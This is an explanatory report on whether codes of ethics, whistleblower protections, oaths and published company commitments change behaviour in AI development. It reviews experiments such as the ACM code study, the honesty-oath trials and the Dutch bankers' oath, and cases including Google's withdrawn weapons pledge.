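# Codes of ethics, whistleblowing and professional norms in AI development: how they work and whether they change behaviour

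## What these tools are and how they are supposed to work

Codes of ethics, reporting channels, legal protection for whistleblowers and professional norms are meant to influence how people behave at work. Finance, medicine, engineering and aviation have relied on them for decades. Governments, professional bodies and companies now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They hope these tools will lead staff to build AI more safely, secure it better, and speak up when a colleague or employer does not meet these standards.

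Part of the case for these tools rests on the limits of regulation. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), a law review article first published in 2019 and concerned with discrimination by algorithms, argued for codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection because legislators were reluctant to act and the industry knew far more than the public. California and New York have since passed laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Developers therefore still write much of the text that binds them.

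### Four terms

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which describes it as disclosure by former or current members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies "that may be able to effect action". The definition covers reports inside the organisation as well as reports to a regulator or the press, a point on which earlier writers disagreed. It excludes employees who only suggest a better way of doing things, and it assumes that the person reporting lacks the authority to stop the practice.

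In AI, the term "whistleblowing" has to cover reports of danger as well as wrongdoing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That may be plainly risky yet legal. An engineer who told the board would be using an internal channel, and one who told a regulator or a journalist would be making an external disclosure. If the company then sidelined, dismissed or sued the engineer, that would be retaliation.

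An ethical statement is any published text on how people or organisations ought to behave, whether a code, a set of principles, a pledge or an oath. For example, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the 2024 Seoul summit, promising, among other things, to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it.

Professional norms are the standards of conduct that members of an occupation expect of each other, whoever employs them. Security researchers, for instance, commonly warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. A similar norm is only beginning to form in AI. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as an open question how much notice an outside tester should give a developer. They add that a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others, so warning a single developer privately may leave most of the exposed companies uninformed.

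Security culture is the shared habits and beliefs that lead staff to protect sensitive systems and information and to report weaknesses. Suppose an engineer sees a colleague copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, to an unapproved machine. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In a good security culture, the engineer reports the copying the same day, and nobody on the team sees the report as a betrayal.

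### What insiders know, and the two dangers

Staff matter more in AI than in many industries because they use the product long before anyone else. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Delaney and colleagues add that some insiders work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's safety filters, and that a company may never release some models.

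Outsiders depend on what developers choose to tell them. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Outsiders also could not tell whether the leading developers had put in place several basic protections for model weights, such as access controls and the detection of insider threats. Employees often can, and they may also know of a failed test or an unpatched weakness that has not been made public.

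A security culture has to deal with two dangers that are easily confused: theft or leakage, and unsafe conduct by the company itself. An employee or contractor, perhaps working with a foreign government, might take the weights or the company's secrets. Managers might also cut a test short to meet a launch date. Leaders want to hear about theft because the company is the victim, but reports of unsafe conduct may go to the people who made the decision. The remedies also conflict, because guarding secrets means restricting information, while exposing unsafe conduct may mean disclosing some of it.

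### From noticing to correction

All of these tools rely on the same chain of events. A person notices a problem, judges it wrong, decides to act and finds a way to report it. Someone with power then listens, and the organisation corrects the problem. Others who see this come to expect problems to be corrected, and some hold back from similar conduct. Near and Miceli describe a shorter version with four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and whether to report it, and the organisation decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. Punishment also matters to other staff, who judge a channel partly by what happened to the last person who used it.

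The success rates of the steps in such a chain multiply. If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time when the previous step had succeeded, the organisation would correct only about a quarter of its problems (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). Making one step succeed every time would raise that to about a third. If any step always failed, the organisation would correct none of its problems.

The tools act at different places:

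| Tool | Where in the chain it acts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Security culture | Noticing, finding a route | Staff recognise a breach and know whom to call |
| Ethical statements | Judging | Staff can compare what they see with a written standard |
| Professional norms | Judging, deciding to act | Peers outside the company approve of the report |
| Legal protection | Deciding to act | Retaliation becomes less likely, or less costly to the victim |
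| Reward programmes | Deciding to act | The state pays for useful information |
| Internal channels | Finding a route, being heard | A named recipient has a duty to read and answer reports |
| External disclosure | Being heard, correction | The report reaches someone the company does not control |

The judging step is harder in AI than in the fields that supply most of the evidence. Near and Miceli expected people to report more readily when they could verify the activity and saw it as clearly wrong and serious. A forged invoice meets those conditions, but a safety test that looks too short may not, because competent colleagues can disagree about how much testing is enough and no harm has yet occurred. Employees can check conduct against a specific promise such as "we will test before deployment" much more easily than against a general value such as "we act responsibly".

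These tools have the least influence over whether a problem gets corrected. A whistleblower by definition lacks the authority to fix the problem, and a hotline gives its operator no power over a product launch. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, distinguishes internal reports, which can prevent harm because a compliance department may remove the opportunity for it before or during the act, from external reports, which mostly deter harm through the threat of sanctions. The two depend on each other. In Iwasaki's model, a company that has no reason to fear a later report to a regulator goes ahead with the harmful act whether or not anyone complains internally, and employees who foresee this have little reason to complain.

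### The reporting decision as an inequality

The decision to act can be written as a comparison. A person reports if

*pB* + *M* > *qL*

Here *p* is the chance that someone acts on the report, *B* is the value the person puts on having the problem corrected, and *M* is the guilt they would feel for having known and said nothing. On the other side, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is how much the person would lose from it. *B*, *M* and *L* have to be measured on the same scale, and *p* and *q* are the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A reward programme would add a term on the left.

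For example, an engineer might learn that her company put a model into internal use before anyone had finished testing it for dangerous capabilities. The numbers here are invented. She puts *B* at 50, *M* at 5 and *L* at 60, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that a report would change anything and a 40% chance that she would suffer for it. The left side is 0.2 × 50 + 5 = 15 and the right side is 0.4 × 60 = 24, so she stays silent.

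| Change | *pB* + *M* | *qL* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 24 | Silence |
| Chance of action rises to 40% | 25 | 24 | Report |
| Chance of retaliation falls to 20% | 15 | 12 | Report |
| Chance of retaliation falls to 30% | 15 | 18 | Silence |
| Moral cost of silence doubles to 10 | 20 | 24 | Silence |
| Moral cost doubles and chance of retaliation falls to 30% | 20 | 18 | Report |

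A code of ethics that doubled her sense of guilt would not be enough to make her report, and neither would a modest improvement in legal protection, but the two together would. This is a reason for caution about studies that test one tool in isolation and find no effect, since the tool may have moved people closer to reporting but not far enough for them to do it.

If the same engineer sees a stranger walk out with a company laptop, she might put the chance of action at 90% and the chance of retaliation at 5%. The left side is then 50 and the right side is 3, so she reports it without much thought. Evidence that staff readily report thefts and suspicious emails is therefore a poor guide to whether they would report their own chief executive.

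A 1981 survey of US federal employees, which Near and Miceli cite, supports the inequality's main terms. About 80% of respondents named the prospect of success as one of the two factors that mattered most to them, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suspected, however, that people do not simply add the terms together. They suggested that people who think a report would be futile do not weigh retaliation at all. Under the inequality, a person with a strong enough conscience reports even when *p* is zero, but on their account that person would usually stay quiet. If they are right, stronger legal protection will do little to encourage reporting in a company where staff think that nobody listens.

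People also face the decision more than once. Iwasaki cites interviews with whistleblowers in fraud cases against pharmaceutical companies, where 18 of 22 employees had raised the matter internally before they sued. He attributes this partly to regulators demanding better evidence than compliance departments do, which takes time to collect. The interviews covered only people who ended up suing, so they cannot show how often an internal report settles the matter.

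### Three grades of evidence

Research on whether these tools work uses three kinds of measure. The weakest is stated intention, as when people in a vignette study read about a situation and say what they would do. Observed behaviour is better. Organisational outcomes, such as fewer frauds, accidents or thefts, are best in principle because the tools exist to produce them.

Answers about imagined cases seem a fair guide to which factors affect whistleblowing, but a poor guide to the size of their effects. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious economic crime at their current company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said whether they would report an imagined case. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in both groups. On a five-point scale, each extra point of fear went with a 0.32-point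 drop in reporting among people who had faced a real case and a 0.08-point drop in intended reporting among the others. This probably overstates the difference, because real decisions could score only 1 or 5, while imagined ones could fall anywhere between. When Oelrich compared only the firm answers in a yes-or-no model, the two effects were close and the difference was not statistically significant. However, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, had earlier pooled 26 samples and found that some factors related differently to intentions and to actual reports, though they had to compare studies of different designs.

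Behaviour is hard to observe in real companies because, as Butler, Serra and Spagnolo explain in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), the data contain only the wrongdoing that came to light and the reports that people made. They cite a study of 216 securities lawsuits against large US corporations in which employees had brought the case forward about 18% of the time, but nobody knows how many other employees knew and kept quiet. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see every offence and whether each employee reports it. In the one Butler and colleagues ran, "managers" could break the law to enrich themselves and their "employees" at the expense of other participants, and employees could pay to expose them. The experiment could not reproduce the prospect of losing a career.

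It is hard to tell whether these tools cause better outcomes, because well-run companies may have both good reporting channels and few scandals even if the channels didn't prevent any. A careful experiment on behaviour can therefore be more informative than a loose correlation with outcomes. For frontier AI, evidence about outcomes is the best grade of evidence but also the scarcest, because the worst outcomes that the tools aim to prevent are rare or have never happened, and a disaster that somebody averted may leave no public trace.

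### Why a count of reports is ambiguous

The number of reports a company receives is the easiest thing for it to measure, but it is hard to interpret. It depends on how many problems exist, what share of them people notice, and what share of those they report. If staff notice every problem, a company with 100 problems whose staff report one in ten receives 10 reports, and so does a company with 20 problems whose staff report half. A rise from 10 to 20 reports could mean that conduct has got worse or that trust has improved.

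Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, she expected better-led units to make fewer errors but found that they had higher rates of detected error. She concluded that the rate reflected both the errors and nurses' willingness to report them. With only eight units, the finding is suggestive at most, but a manager who ranked the units by their error counts could have punished the better-led ones.

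A much larger dataset points the same way. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. In an early version of the results, which they described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), companies that used their reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. These companies were also older and more profitable, so the reporting systems may not explain the difference. The result is still evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, because companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits if report counts mainly tracked misconduct.

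A low number of reports can be a worse sign than a high one. A NAVEX Global article on the same research (2018) describes leadership teams whose stated goal was to have no reports at all. A company can easily meet that goal if staff do not know the hotline exists or do not feel comfortable using it. NAVEX sells reporting hotlines and so has an interest in heavy use, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting the company.

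Written policies do not resolve the ambiguity either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for a "strong speak-up culture", quoting as evidence a passage from the company's framework in which it promises reporting channels, anonymity and protection from retaliation. The passage shows that a reporting route exists on paper. A more informative figure would be the share of employees who saw a problem and reported it. A company can estimate this with an anonymous survey, similar to Oelrich's, that first asks whether people have seen something wrong and then asks what they did about it.

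## Do codes of ethics and oaths change what individuals do?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. The code's duties include building systems that are "robustly and usably secure", according to NSPE's column for professional engineers, *Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?* (2019). ACM intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it influences them.

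### The experiment with the ACM code

The researchers wrote 11 short cases, each with two possible actions. They had hoped to collect dilemmas through interviews, but a pilot suggested that people might not remember such decisions or might not want to discuss them face to face. So the researchers took most of the cases from questions that programmers had posted on an internet forum, and adapted the rest from an earlier study of business students. In one case, based on Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, the developer could write software to cheat a test. Another was based on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, and gave the developer the option of taking company data home.

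The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. They imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly chose 29 students and 49 professionals, told them that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in each case, or that they were unsure.

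The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 cases, for either students or professionals. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a vaguer appeal to ethics.

### What the null result can exclude

The groups were small. With 49 people in one group and 56 in the other, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points, such as 50% against 77%. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. The researchers also tested each case separately and corrected for the number of tests, which made differences even harder to detect. A single score across all 11 cases would have been more sensitive.

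The Dieselgate case shows what this means in practice. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of 56 (38%) in the control group. If *a* and *b* are the two shares and *m* and *n* the sizes of the groups, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(*a* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

The estimated effect of the code is a rise of 5 ± 19 percentage points in the share of people who cheated, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 24. Halving the number of cheats would have lowered the share by 19 points, and the data are evidence against an effect that large. They are compatible with the code cutting cheating by a quarter or having no effect.

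In some cases, few participants gave answers that the code could have improved. In the Waymo case, for example, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at work instead of downloading the data to a personal drive. Some of the control group may also have known the code already, since 39 of the 105 professionals were aware that ACM had one.

Studies of imagined cases may also miss real effects. *Bad apples, bad cases, and bad barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined decades of research on unethical choices at work and unexpectedly found that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. A code could likewise affect behaviour at work more than it affects questionnaire answers. Reading a code once is also very different from training under it for years. On the other hand, people risk nothing by giving the ethical answer on a questionnaire,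 and 40% of the professionals still said they would write the cheating software.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of what happened to others may influence developers more than a list of principles. But this result came from a follow-up question, not the randomised comparison, so the students who mentioned the scandal may have differed in other ways. Only one professional mentioned it.

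Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect.

### Engineers who build AI

A larger experiment observed what machine learning engineers did, rather than what they said they would do. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 of them build an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found on a job application. About four fifths were on a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and most of the rest were freelancers. One group got training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, which tends to produce biased predictions, and a second got representative data. A third got the unrepresentative data and a short reminder that algorithms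 can be biased. A fourth got both, plus a plain-language paper on how to correct the problem.

The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given the paper did not follow its advice, and as a group they built worse algorithms than the engineers who received only the reminder. Better data reduced bias the most, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. Cowgill and colleagues did not test a code of ethics, but their result suggests that a code's effect is limited by whether engineers have the skill to avoid a harm and use it.

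Developers have also begun to write ethical rules for their AI coding agents. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 instruction files for these agents and found that the ethical rules mostly protect developers and others involved in the project, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. Nobody has tested whether the agents follow these rules. Some of the rules are as vague as any written for people. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) describes a project that tells its agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI" without specifying when the rule applies or what enforces it.

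### Having a code and enforcing it

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño treated having a code and enforcing it as separate factors, because a company can publish a code and never act on it. *The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, a related meta-analysis, links fewer unethical choices to enforced codes, strong ethical cultures and a climate in which people look after each other.

This pattern is plausible, because an employee who has seen a colleague disciplined under a code learns that the employer takes the code seriously. But *Good apples in good barrels* points out that the finding on enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. As with reporting channels, the companies that enforce their codes may also simply be the well-run ones. The same paper argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, enforcement would have the least effect on the staff whose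 conduct is most worrying.

### Reminders and signatures

If codes work by bringing ethics to mind, a reminder just before a decision should help. For some years, two famous experiments seemed to show that it did.

In an experiment published in 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked 229 people to find pairs of numbers that add up to ten in a series of grids, with a chance of payment for each grid solved. Beforehand, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat by reporting their own scores, the book group claimed 4.22 grids on average and the Commandments group 2.77. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual conventions.

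Researchers at 25 laboratories later repeated the experiment using a plan the original team had checked. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) included 19 of the laboratories, with 4,674 participants, in its main analysis. People who could cheat claimed 0.11 *more* grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. This interval excludes any reduction close to the original 1.45.

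However, people cheated little in the replication, so a reminder had little to prevent. People in the book group who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 more in the original. The replication is strong evidence that the original result was wrong or does not generalise, but weaker evidence that reminders fail where temptation is high.

In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They ran two laboratory studies, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers who reported their mileage. Governments put time and money into applying the finding.

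All five authors later joined two colleagues to test the finding again in six studies with 5,794 participants in total, and found no effect in any of them (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). One of the six repeated the first laboratory study with 1,235 people, and the effect on claimed performance fell from about one standard deviation to 0.04. Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers in the field study had differed in mileage by some 15,000 miles before it began, a gap that random assignment should not produce. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, published evidence that someone had fabricated data in the field study, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

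The experiments compared two places for a signature, so they provide little evidence about codes in general. Kristal and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about oaths or honour codes from their result. It does give some reason to doubt that a tick-box at the top of a safety report will make the report more honest.

### Oaths in the laboratory

Oaths have a better record. In *Truth-telling under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) showed senders the roll of a die and had them send a message about it to a partner, who then guessed the number. Depending on the round, a false message could benefit the sender, the partner, both or neither. Before the game, the researchers invited some senders to sign an oath to tell the truth, and almost all did. The instructions described the choice neutrally to some groups, as picking a message, and to others as a choice between telling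 the truth and lying. Each of the four groups had 60 senders, who made four decisions each.

| Share of messages that were false | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Instructions that called a lie a lie | 25.4% | 17.1% |

With neutral instructions, the difference could easily be due to chance. With the blunter instructions, it was statistically significant, and selfish lies, which gained the sender a little at the partner's expense, fell from 35% to 17%. The neutral result is not quite settled, because the oath reduced lying with neutral instructions in a version where each person made a single decision.

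Under neutral instructions, people who lied after taking the oath took about 37 seconds to decide, compared with 31 seconds for liars who had not taken it. The researchers infer that the oath-takers knew they were lying and hesitated, but found it easier to excuse when nobody had described it as lying.

The largest test so far found that honesty oaths can reduce dishonesty, but that the effect depends on their wording. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played an online tax game for money. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant benefit. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best, so a committee drafting an oath should not rely on its own sense of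 what sounds binding. A smaller set of seven studies, in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, found a small average reduction in dishonesty of 0.13 standard deviations.

Oaths also seem to affect some kinds of conduct, and some people, more than others. Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, asked online workers to flip coins and report the results. An oath reduced the share who told big lies by about 27% but had no effect on shirking. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, found in tax experiments that an oath changed the behaviour of people who lied some of the time but left the number of habitual liars unchanged.

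### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to swear an oath. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre when balancing competing interests. Staff are personally responsible for keeping the oath and can face consequences if they break it.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent 51 trained actors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large banks. Each actor asked to borrow €8,000 for a car but mentioned having €12,000 in savings and no plans for it. Using the savings would usually have been cheaper for the customer, but a loan would have been better for the bank. In a third of the visits, the actor first said they had heard about the oath and asked what it was for. In another third, the actor complained that their own bank cared more about profit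 than customers and asked how this bank protected customers' interests.

With no reminder, 46.3% of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings, compared with 29.9% after a question about the oath. This 16-point gap is statistically significant, but with 67 visits in each group, its approximate confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 33 points. After the question about customers' interests, the figure was 35.8%, which was not significantly different from no reminder. Weitzel and Kirchler take this as a sign that the oath itself has an additional effect. However, the difference between the two reminders is only four advisers and could easily be chance.

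Every adviser had sworn the oath, so the study measured the effect of a reminder and could not show whether taking the oath changed behaviour. Nearly half of these advisers pushed the loan when nobody mentioned the oath. The reminder also came from a customer, who might complain about bad advice, so fear of the consequences may explain part of the reminder's effect.

Before the results were known, the researchers surveyed 122 Dutch policy experts, who overestimated the effect of the reminders. Weitzel and Kirchler also describe a similar study by Harms (2018), in which a Dutch bank's ethics training had no detectable effect on the advice its staff gave.

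### An oath for AI developers

People outside medicine have often borrowed the idea of the Hippocratic oath. After the 2008 financial crisis, business students at Harvard wrote an oath for MBA graduates. In 2018, two Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Harry Shum, suggested that an oath for programmers could make sense. That same year, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a draft oath for AI practitioners based on the Hippocratic one.

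The experiments suggest that a general oath would do little. Jacquemet and colleagues found the clearest effect when people had sworn to tell the truth and the instructions then called a false message a lie. An engineer who has sworn to benefit humanity probably doesn't think of dropping two days of safety tests as harming humanity. A promise such as "I will not describe a model as tested when planned tests were skipped" leaves less room for excuses because it names the act.

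Even a well-worded oath would probably work better for some problems than others. A misleading safety report is a kind of lie, and oaths reduce lying. Careless testing is closer to shirking, which the oath for online workers did not change. The people a company worries about most may resemble the habitual liars, who were also unaffected. If the oath were voluntary, the most conscientious engineers would take it first, so comparing them with their colleagues would make it look more effective than it was.

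Timing also matters. In the laboratory, people signed and soon afterwards decided whether to lie. An engineer might face the hard decision years after taking an oath, as the Dutch advisers did, and their behaviour clearly improved only when someone mentioned the oath at the moment of decision. A company could easily copy that by having the chair of a launch review read out the relevant promise before the vote.

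All of these oath experiments measured whether people were honest themselves, and none measured whether people who had taken an oath were more willing to report someone else. Reporting is harder to ask of staff at an AI company because, unlike lying less in a game, it brings the risk of retaliation.

### Something to cite and something to enforce

Defenders of codes can reply that these experiments test the wrong thing. In their view, a code is meant to give an employee who objects a text to point to and an employer a standard to enforce, not to change a private choice made by someone reading it alone. McNamara and colleagues themselves note that earlier writers credited codes with, among other benefits, giving employees a reason to refuse unethical work. ACM calls its booklet containing the code and worked examples "just the starting point".

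The reply is reasonable, and the vignette experiment cannot refute it, because no participant had to persuade a manager. The Dutch study comes closest to testing it. When a customer brought up the oath, the adviser behaved differently. An engineer quoting a code to a manager would hope for roughly the same effect, but a customer can leave, while an engineer usually depends on the manager for a job.

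The Volkswagen case suggests the opposite. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at the company raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities. The engineers could cite the law, which is stronger than a code, because the cars exceeded legal pollution limits, but the company went ahead anyway. Being able to cite a rule helps only when the person hearing the objection has some reason to care about that rule.

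A code also helps only if the listener has heard of it. Just 51 of the 105 professionals in the ACM experiment were familiar with the ACM. A manager would at least know the employer's own code, such as its published AI principles, but the employer can rewrite it.

The meta-analyses offer some support for the view that enforcement matters, with the weaknesses already described, but they concern codes that organisations apply to their own staff. ACM can discipline its members, but a developer who loses membership can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses a licence. To test the defenders' claim directly, researchers could give some teams a specific code and others none, have a member of each team object to a risky decision, and record how often the team changed the decision.

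## Do AI companies keep their published commitments?

An engineer who objects to a risky decision can cite the company's public promises as well as a professional code. Outsiders can rarely enforce such promises as contracts, but a company that breaks one may still lose staff or customers, or be sued.

### How a promise can bind a company

Skilled AI researchers can usually find another job, so people who joined a company because of its promises can threaten to leave if it drops those promises. A public scandal can also drive away customers and give legislators a reason to act.

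In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can treat a company's broken promise as deception even if no law required the company to make it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the settlement.

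Investors can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares. This threat matters more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. But courts distinguish statements of fact from statements of ideals. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's code of conduct, and shareholders sued, claiming the code had misled them. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it regarded the code as aspirational. A company is therefore safer in court if it writes "we develop AI responsibly" than if it writes "an outside tester examined this model for four weeks before release".

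Leaving aside managers who keep their word on principle, a company has a reason to keep a promise if

*dP* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost of keeping the promise, *d* is the chance that outsiders find out about a breach, and *P* is what the company loses if they do. When outsiders cannot see whether the company has kept its promise, *d* is close to zero and even a large penalty has little effect. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, in which case it risks bad publicity but nobody can accuse it of deception.

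### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. After the work became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract.

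Pichai published a set of AI principles six days later. Seven were general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. He also listed four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

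The pledge seems to have influenced at least one decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract needed, so it may have given up less than the contract's value suggests.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not rule out any type of product.

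The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years. Staff had considerable leverage when they obtained it, but no formal power to stop Google from removing it. But its precise wording made the change easy to see, and newspapers around the world reported it. If Google had published only the seven objectives, it could have taken on weapons work without changing them.

### Mittelstadt's argument against principles

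In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, gave reasons to expect little from published AI principles. At least 84 initiatives had issued them by then, and many had converged on ideas close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

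Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of the people its product affects. Doctors can also learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history, and medicine has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice. A doctor who behaves badly can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit, while most AI developers face no comparable consequences.

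Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what they mean. Two companies can sign the same document endorsing fairness without either giving anything up, even if one means equal error rates for men and women and the other means ignoring sex altogether.

Defenders of company commitments can reply that the argument applies to values such as fairness, but much less to promises such as "we will hire an outside auditor by 31 December". People don't need a shared professional tradition to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. This reply works well against the complaint that principles are hard to put into practice and partly addresses the concern about accountability, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Google's weapons pledge was fairly specific, and the company dropped it when its view of its interests changed.

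Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company is keeping a specific promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Only insiders could see whether it was doing so. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share.

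### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, tried a vague requirement and then a more specific one. In 2020 its organisers told authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of the statements. These covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed widely in how specific they were and in whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance on what to write, and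 more openness about how the conference uses the statements.

The organisers dropped the separate statement in 2021 and put social impact into a checklist that also covered reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. One question asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. This made the organisers' expectations clearer and made it harder to write only about benefits, though a single sentence could be enough to answer yes. Neither the statement nor the checklist shows whether anyone did different research as a result. Authors typically write such a section when the work is finished, so even a thoughtful one may come too late to change the research.

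### The 2023 White House commitments

The best direct evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns eight commitments they made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect model weights, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

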